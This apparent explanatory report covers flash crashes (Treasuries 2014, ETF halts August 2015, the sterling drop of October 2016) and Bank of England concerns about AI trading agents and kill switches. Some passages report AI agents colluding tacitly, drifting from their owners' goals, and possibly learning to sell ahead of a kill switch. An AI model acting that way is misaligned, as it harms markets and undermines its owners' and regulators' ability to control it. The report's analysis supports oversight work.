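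The turning point is a better hint that programs reacted to a common signal. Futures traders could see only the ten best price levels on each side of the book. Around 9:39, rising prices brought several large orders to sell 30-year futures within those ten levels. Prices turned at about that moment, although they never reached most of the orders. Traders or programs that compare the amounts on each side of the book would have seen a sudden surplus of sellers. The timing fits, but again nobody has shown that the appearance of these orders caused the reversal.

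The U.S. Department of the Treasury and the other agencies concluded that there was no single cause. This is weaker evidence that the programs had formed a self-reinforcing loop than people sometimes claim, because failing to find a trigger doesn't prove that a loop existed. But the investigators' data did make one huge order, a typing error or a rush by one type of investor unlikely, and showed that the price moved a long way while the main traders' holdings barely changed.

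### The Bank of England's warnings about AI agents

Central banks now worry that AI agents could behave in similar ways. These are systems that can plan and carry out a series of actions by themselves, and might devise a trading strategy as well as execute it. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed the risks of AI models to financial stability in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*. By November 2026, Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

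Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* in June 2026 that agents responding similarly to the same trigger could worsen price swings when markets are already under stress, especially if their goals have drifted from those their owners gave them (Breeden, 2026). She also raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails such as kill switches, and doubted that people could realistically approve every action an agent takes.

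The committee returned to the subject in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), scheduled for 26 November. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent worked as intended. In 2012, the UK government's experts had made the same point about ordinary trading programs.

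A simplified case shows the danger of a shared trigger. Suppose 100 agents read the news, and each has a 5% chance of believing a given false report and selling. If they judge independently, about five will sell, and the chance of 20 or more selling is below one in a million. If they all run on the same AI model and always reach the same judgement, all 100 will sell on one false report in twenty, and none will sell on the others. The average number of sellers is five in both cases, and testing any one agent would show the same 5% error rate. Real agents would fall between these two cases, because their owners give them different instructions and information.

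Collusion is a separate risk, and it can also arise without any agreement. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which trading programs learned by trial and error. Although the programs could not communicate, they came to hold back their trades and earn higher profits together. In some settings they learned to punish a rival that traded too aggressively. In others, they all developed the same bias towards caution while learning. The second result is closer to the Bank's concern because it comes from programs that learn in the same way.

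### How far agents trade today

Ordinary trading programs have long placed orders without asking anyone, but people choose their strategies. Few firms seem to have handed that choice to AI agents. Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. A survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026 found wider use across finance as a whole, as Business Quarter reported:

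| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within set restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows, and the survey covered much more than trading, so an agent in the second row might be handling customer complaints. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that traders expect little change soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an obvious interest in saying so, and Breeden warned that the situation could change quickly.

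### Which part of the warning past events support

The Treasury event is good evidence for the warning about liquidity. Banks and trading firms each had sound reasons to offer less as prices became more volatile, and together they left too few orders in the book for large trades. Agents instructed to limit losses would have the same reasons. But some of those who withdrew were people acting on their own judgment. Several market participants told the agencies that they had switched off their automatic quotes and gone back to trading by hand or by phone, so keeping people in charge would not necessarily have kept enough orders in the book.

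The idea that programs all act alike has less support. The AP tweet gave traders a common trigger, but people probably responded to it first, and in 2025 journalists and traders also fell for a false report. In 2014 the trading firms' programs split into two groups, and the agencies thought the market-making group was probably an important reason why prices never skipped from one level to another without trades in between. Of the 37 trading firms active in the bonds themselves, ten did 94% of the trading by those firms. If those ten came to rely on agents built on the same model, the split could disappear, because programs in both groups might start to make the same decisions.

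Researchers can vary the traders in a simulated market, which they cannot do with October 2014 itself. Project Logos, which has AI agents manage portfolios in an artificial market, involves the Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. It aims to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding, in which agents copy one another or make the same choice. In April, after a parliamentary committee accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what would happen, Breeden told the committee that testing would concentrate on herding that could deepen a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

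## Trading halts and automatic orders: funds in August 2015 and the pound in October 2016

Exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices move too fast. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted hundreds of funds, many of them several times, during a steep fall in share prices. On 7 October 2016, the pound lost about 9% against the dollar in under a minute, and the Chicago futures exchange paused trading in sterling futures during the fall. The pauses gave some traders time to think but deprived others of prices they relied on.

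### How an exchange-traded fund keeps its price

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) owns a basket of securities, often every share in an index. The price of the fund's own shares can differ from the value of those holdings, but arbitrage normally keeps the two close. Some large trading firms can return fund shares to the fund in exchange for the underlying shares, or do the reverse. If the fund trades at $99 while its holdings are worth $100, such a firm buys the fund, sells the holdings and earns $1 with almost no risk. Its buying pushes the fund's price back up.

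The firm must know what the holdings are worth and be able to sell them. Suppose each $100 share of a fund represents $10 of stock in each of ten companies. After bad news overnight, six of the $10 holdings open at $9.50 each, and the other four stocks have not started trading. The fund is trading at $92.

| If the four missing companies open | Holdings are worth | Buying the fund at $92 brings |
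|---|---|---|
| 5% lower, like the other six | $95 | a gain of $3 |
| 20% lower | $89 | a loss of $3 |

A calculation that uses the previous day's prices for the four halted stocks values the fund at $97, so the fund looks cheap. A careful trader knows that this figure is out of date and can hedge only by selling shares of the six companies still trading, which are worth $57. That trader may bid $88 or nothing at all. If the exchange then halts the fund too, anyone who has just bought it cannot sell it for several minutes.

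### The morning of 24 August 2015

Share prices had already fallen in Asia. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the summary of a research note by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, which gives this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:25 a.m. | S&P 500 futures reach their limit of a 5% fall and pause until 9:30 |
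| 9:30 a.m. | The stock market opens. SPY, the most heavily traded S&P 500 fund, starts 5.2% below Friday's close |
| By 9:35 a.m. | SPY has been down 7.8%. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) has opened 38% of its S&P 500 companies |
| By 9:40 a.m. | SPY is back above its opening price |
| By 9:45 a.m. | The NYSE has opened 86% of its S&P 500 companies |
| Close | SPY is down 4.2% |

The NYSE opened late because it lets market makers set opening prices by hand when buying and selling orders are badly out of balance. On an average day it opens 98% of its securities by 9:35, according to the exchange's own study of that day in August 2015, *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016). Other exchanges were already trading the same shares, so traders had some prices to use, but not the NYSE prices they trusted most.

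Meanwhile, investors were selling at any price. In the first half-hour, market orders for funds on NYSE Arca, the sister exchange that lists most ETFs, were 7.7 times their July level. Many had probably started as stop-loss orders. In the opening minutes, the number of fund shares waiting near the best prices was more than 90% below normal. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) describes a financial adviser whose clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes. The adviser's orders to sell after a 15% fall went through at losses of about 30%. According to ThinkAdvisor's *How exchange rules can ease turbulent markets* (2017), some funds traded more than 40% away from the value of their holdings.

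### Limit up-limit down

After the 2010 crash, US regulators and exchanges developed a rule called limit up-limit down, which came into force in 2013. It works in four steps:

1. Each share or fund has a reference price, normally its average price over the last five minutes.
2. Nobody may trade it outside a band around that price. The band is 5% either way for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10% for most others. It is twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day and the last 25.
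3. If the best offer falls to the bottom of the band, or the best bid rises to the top, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders there.
4. If they do not, trading stops on every exchange for at least five minutes.

There were 1,278 such halts on 24 August, compared with 39 on a typical day. InvestmentNews reported that 1,058 of them affected 327 exchange-traded products, mostly ETFs, while 80% of such products had no halts.

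More than 60% of the halts stopped prices from rising. Most of those came after 9:45, when the bands narrowed to their usual width. Wilson and colleagues quote a market maker who called this "elevator down" and "stairs up". Three falls of 10% take a fund from $100 to $72.90, and it then needs seven rises of 5% to get back to $100. If each halt ends at the price where it began, the six halts between those rises take at least half an hour, even if every trader agrees that the fund is worth $100.

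A separate market-wide circuit breaker, which stops all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, never triggered. Based on the latest trade prices, the shares held by SPY, a fund that tracks the index, fell 8%. The published index fell only 5.2%, probably because it used Friday's closing price for every company whose shares had not yet opened on the NYSE.

### Why some funds halted and others did not

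Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, a study for the SEC, reported that 302 of 1,569 ETFs paused at least once. They compared 926 of the funds in detail. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. Funds in the quarter with the largest drops in the number of waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as those in the quarter with the smallest drops. Gerig and Murphy concluded that a rush of trading and a shortage of orders together caused the price swings. Their evidence on waiting orders is stronger than their evidence on volume, because they measured waiting orders in the first minute, before most halts. They measured volume over the whole first hour, so the halts could have affected it.

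The strongest predictor of a pause was how closely a fund normally followed the S&P 500. Funds that followed it most closely were 21 times as likely to pause as those that followed it least, perhaps because investors in a hurry to get out of US shares sold these funds first. A fund's size and the usual depth of its order book did not help predict a pause, but heavy everyday trading may have given some protection. In the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), which covers 462 ETFs, only one of the 48 most heavily traded halted, compared with 23% of the least traded.

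Missing prices for the underlying shares cannot fully explain the funds' abnormal prices. QQQ, a fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 index, traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37, although every company in it had opened on time. Three other funds follow the S&P 500, so the late openings affected them equally. SPY and a Vanguard fund stayed close to the futures price. The third, IVV, diverged from it, and trading in it was halted twice. Between the two halts, the gap between IVV's buying and selling prices was more than 250 times its usual size, compared with about six times for the other two funds.

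### Whether the halts helped

Fund managers and exchanges largely agreed that the halts had worked. The Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents fund managers, blamed the way trading restarted. Each exchange had its own method, according to ICI's *Traders, Start Your Engines*. NYSE Arca held an auction and limited how far the new price could be from the last one. Some exchanges kept pending orders during a halt, and others sent them back to brokers. When sell orders far exceeded buy orders and the auction price was limited, a fund could reopen and halt again almost at once.

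Market makers told the NYSE that the safeguards had also led them to withdraw. They could not price a fund while trading in its holdings kept halting. They feared that a market-wide halt would leave them unable to sell what they had bought, or that exchanges would later cancel some of their trades but not others. Some reached risk limits that SEC rules require brokers to set. Some of their programs probably treated the unusual prices as faulty data and shut down.

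All these groups had reasons to blame someone else's rules. IVV's behaviour fits the complaint that halts drove traders away, but a shortage of buyers could have caused both the halts and the wide gap between them. The SEC's consultants suggested checking whether options on a fund were still trading normally just before the fund halted. If they were, investors had less need of the halt's protection. Without such a test, it is hard to say how many bad sales the halts prevented. The evidence that they slowed the recovery is better, because hundreds of them stopped trading while prices were rising back.

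Afterwards, NYSE Arca began extending halts when orders were still far out of balance, and the NYSE stopped accepting stop-loss orders. Brokers could still offer them by watching the price themselves and sending a market order when it reached the chosen level.

### Forty seconds in October 2016

Banks and other firms trade currencies directly with one another and on many separate platforms, so nobody can halt the whole market. The Chicago exchange can pause only its own currency futures. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) investigated the pound's fall, and Business Insider India's *Inexperienced traders and electronic trading systems helped caused the pound's 'flash crash'* (2017) describes the stages the BIS identified. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) adds details from one platform that handles 5–10% of trading between the pound and the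 dollar.

| British time, 7 October | What happened |
|---|---|
| Just after midnight | Selling picks up and the pound falls 0.85% in eight seconds |
| About 12:07 a.m. | Sterling futures pause for ten seconds, and the gap between buying and selling prices widens in the currency market |
| 12:07:17 a.m. | Almost no orders to buy pounds are left on the platform |
| 12:09:30 a.m. | The platform's order book begins to refill |
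| By 12:20 a.m. | The pound settles about 2.2% below its starting level |

It was the middle of the night in London and early morning in Asia, when few people trade sterling. The bank staff on duty had less experience with the pound and were allowed to take less risk. BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) also points to stop-loss orders and to sales by traders who needed to hedge options.

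Hedging can force sales much as a stop-loss order does. Suppose a client has bought the right to sell a bank £100 million at $1.20 per pound. The bank loses money if the pound falls far enough, so it sells some pounds in advance, and more as the price approaches $1.20. It might have sold £20 million when the pound was at $1.26 and need to have sold £50 million by the time it reaches $1.20. That fall would make the bank sell another £30 million, whatever it thinks the pound is worth.

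Selling explains only part of the crash. Noss and colleagues estimated from past trading that the observed sales should have lowered the price by between 1.03% and 2.87%. The pound's 1.8% drop in the first 15 seconds fits that range, but the full drop was several times larger than the estimate. Buyers leaving the market presumably caused the rest. The sales data come from one platform, which is a small sample, but sales elsewhere would have had to be far heavier to explain the difference.

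The futures pause may have made buyers leave faster. Some market makers use the futures price to set their own quotes, and they lost that reference when it froze. Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound* quotes the BIS as linking further withdrawals to firms that relied on such data. But buy orders were already falling behind sell orders at about the time of the pause, and Noss's team found it difficult to judge how much the pause mattered.

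### Which traders left

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority had records of about 30,000 trades in sterling derivatives, mostly agreements to exchange currency at a later date. Dealers, including the investment banks, cut their trading from about £32 million a second to £0.2 million, according to *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018). Hedge funds, asset managers and high-frequency traders bought instead, but they bought too little to stop the fall and paid sellers less.

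*Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (Schroeder, Allan and colleagues, 2018), the study behind these figures, tested why the dealers withdrew. One explanation is that they could no longer pass on what they bought. Dealers normally do this by trading with one another, but such trades fell from 61% of the market to 2%, and dealers could offset only 31% of their trades with clients. This explanation fits the data better than the theory that market makers leave when they fear that their customers know more than they do, because the dealers were better informed than their customers. The study also found that shortages of orders in the derivatives and in the currency itself made each other worse. The FCA estimated that this loop made trading conditions in the currency market 12% worse.

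Both people and programs pulled back during the crash, as the Bank of England's markets director said in his speech *Market Functioning* (Salmon, 2017). The crash is therefore poor evidence that only programs leave a market.

### The unknown trigger

Investigators have good evidence that the market was thin, selling was heavy and dealers withdrew, but they do not know who or what started the fall. An early suspect was a *Financial Times* story about the French president's tough line on Brexit, but WatersTechnology's *Pound Crashes Versus Dollar, Questions Remain Around Cause* reported that, according to traders, the fall began ten seconds before the story appeared. Regulators reportedly looked at a Citigroup trader in Japan. The Irish Times' *What caused October's sterling flash crash?* reported the bank's reply that its operations had functioned appropriately in a thin market. The BIS found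 little hard data to support a typing error or market abuse but could not rule out either.

Sinclair (2019) reports in *Anatomy of flash events* that the fall began on several platforms within microseconds of one another. No person can trade that fast by hand, so probably either one program sold on all the platforms at once or several programs reacted to the same price. A person may still have started the program.

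### Whether the pound's crash was one of a series

BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) describes the crash as another in an apparent series of flash events that were reaching more kinds of market. These events had mostly been brief and had not immediately threatened the financial system, but the BIS feared that they could undermine confidence. The retailer Sports Direct lost £15 million in the crash, according to BSI Economics' *Analysis of the flash crash that hit the British pound*. Banks disagreed about how far the pound had fallen. *Sterling flash crash leads to market price confusion* reports that a group of them tried to set the official low at $1.18, although some trades had taken place near $1.13. The choice affected which stop-loss orders should have gone through.

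The yen's jump of January 2019 fits the series fairly well. It came early in the Asian day during a Japanese holiday, and the yen soon fell most of the way back. But by Sinclair's figures, the main move took six minutes, compared with 15 seconds for the pound, and only just reached the size Sinclair requires of a flash event. Sinclair's list of earlier events also includes the Swiss franc's jump of January 2015, which happened because Switzerland's central bank stopped holding the currency down. The franc stayed far above its old level, so its jump was mainly a response to real news.

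On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked part of it and passed $189 billion to a program, which sold $1.4 billion across Europe before the trader cancelled the rest. Swedish shares briefly fell about 8% in a market thinned by a British holiday. The program did as instructed, and no chain of reacting programs was needed to start the fall.

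Traders disagreed about whether the pound's slide to a record low in September 2022 counted as a flash crash. Some told The Full FX, for its article *Did Sterling Flash Crash on Monday?*, that buyers were present for most of the fall, although the rebound was fast and sellers became scarce.

Forced selling played a larger part on 10 October 2025, after the US president threatened new tariffs on China. Cryptocurrency exchanges automatically closed more than $19 billion of bets that traders had made with borrowed money. A token designed to be worth a dollar fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. The tariff threat started the sell-off, but it cannot explain the gap between the token's prices.

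A similar crash and recovery happened without computers in 1962. On 28 May the Dow Jones index fell 5.7%. It fell further the next morning but ended that day up 4.7%, and by 31 May it had recovered the whole loss. The ticker that printed prices ran more than an hour late, so investors were selling on old information. The SEC's inquiry could not identify a cause.

These cases support the idea of a series only loosely, because thin markets and orders placed regardless of price recur but the triggers differ widely. According to the BBC's *No single factor behind sterling flash crash, BIS says*, the BIS also thought that such moves were becoming more frequent as markets grew faster and more automated. That trend is harder to establish, because Sinclair's list begins in 2010, when people started looking for flash events, and earlier records are seldom detailed enough to show a crash that lasted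 40 seconds.

### Kill switches for AI traders

The Bank of England's simulations of AI traders are partly meant to explore safeguards. One is the kill switch that Breeden raised, which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a collapse. Another, according to Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, is to build public policy aims into the agents' goals. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called in September for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In October the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

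The halts of 2015 and 2016 suggest that the designers of a switch would have to find an accurate measure of the market when prices are least reliable. The US circuit breaker did not trigger in 2015 because its index still contained Friday's prices. A switch that relied on prices from a few exchanges could fail in the same way, or stop a healthy market because of one bad data feed.

A halt would also have to cover linked markets at the same time. Halting trading in some shares made funds harder to price, and halting sterling futures may have driven buyers out of the currency market. The Bank could perhaps arrange a joint halt for British shares and their futures, but the pound trades all over the world.

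Stopping only the AI agents would avoid some of this, but it would cancel their bids along with their sales. HFTs were among the firms that bought pounds after the dealers had left. If agents were buying in this way during a future crash, switching them off could deepen the fall. A milder switch could block agents' orders to sell at any price but still let them add orders at stated prices. The Chicago exchange already does this for all traders. It accepted limit orders and rejected market orders during several ten-second pauses in December 2018, according to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018). The exchange said that this had prevented harder falls, though it was again judging its own safeguard.

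Traders will also anticipate any threshold they know about. Market makers held back in 2015 partly because the market was close to the 7% mark, and agents that learn from experience could learn to sell before a switch stops them. Keeping the threshold secret would make this harder, but traders would then fear a halt at any time.

Exchanges need to restart trading as carefully as they halt it. One trader told the NYSE that halts should last until enough orders have arrived, instead of for a fixed time. That would have prevented the repeated halts in some funds, but in a real panic it could leave investors unable to sell for hours.

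A market-wide trading halt is the wrong tool for some failures. Citigroup could have stopped its mistaken order before any of it reached an exchange by setting a hard limit on trade size.
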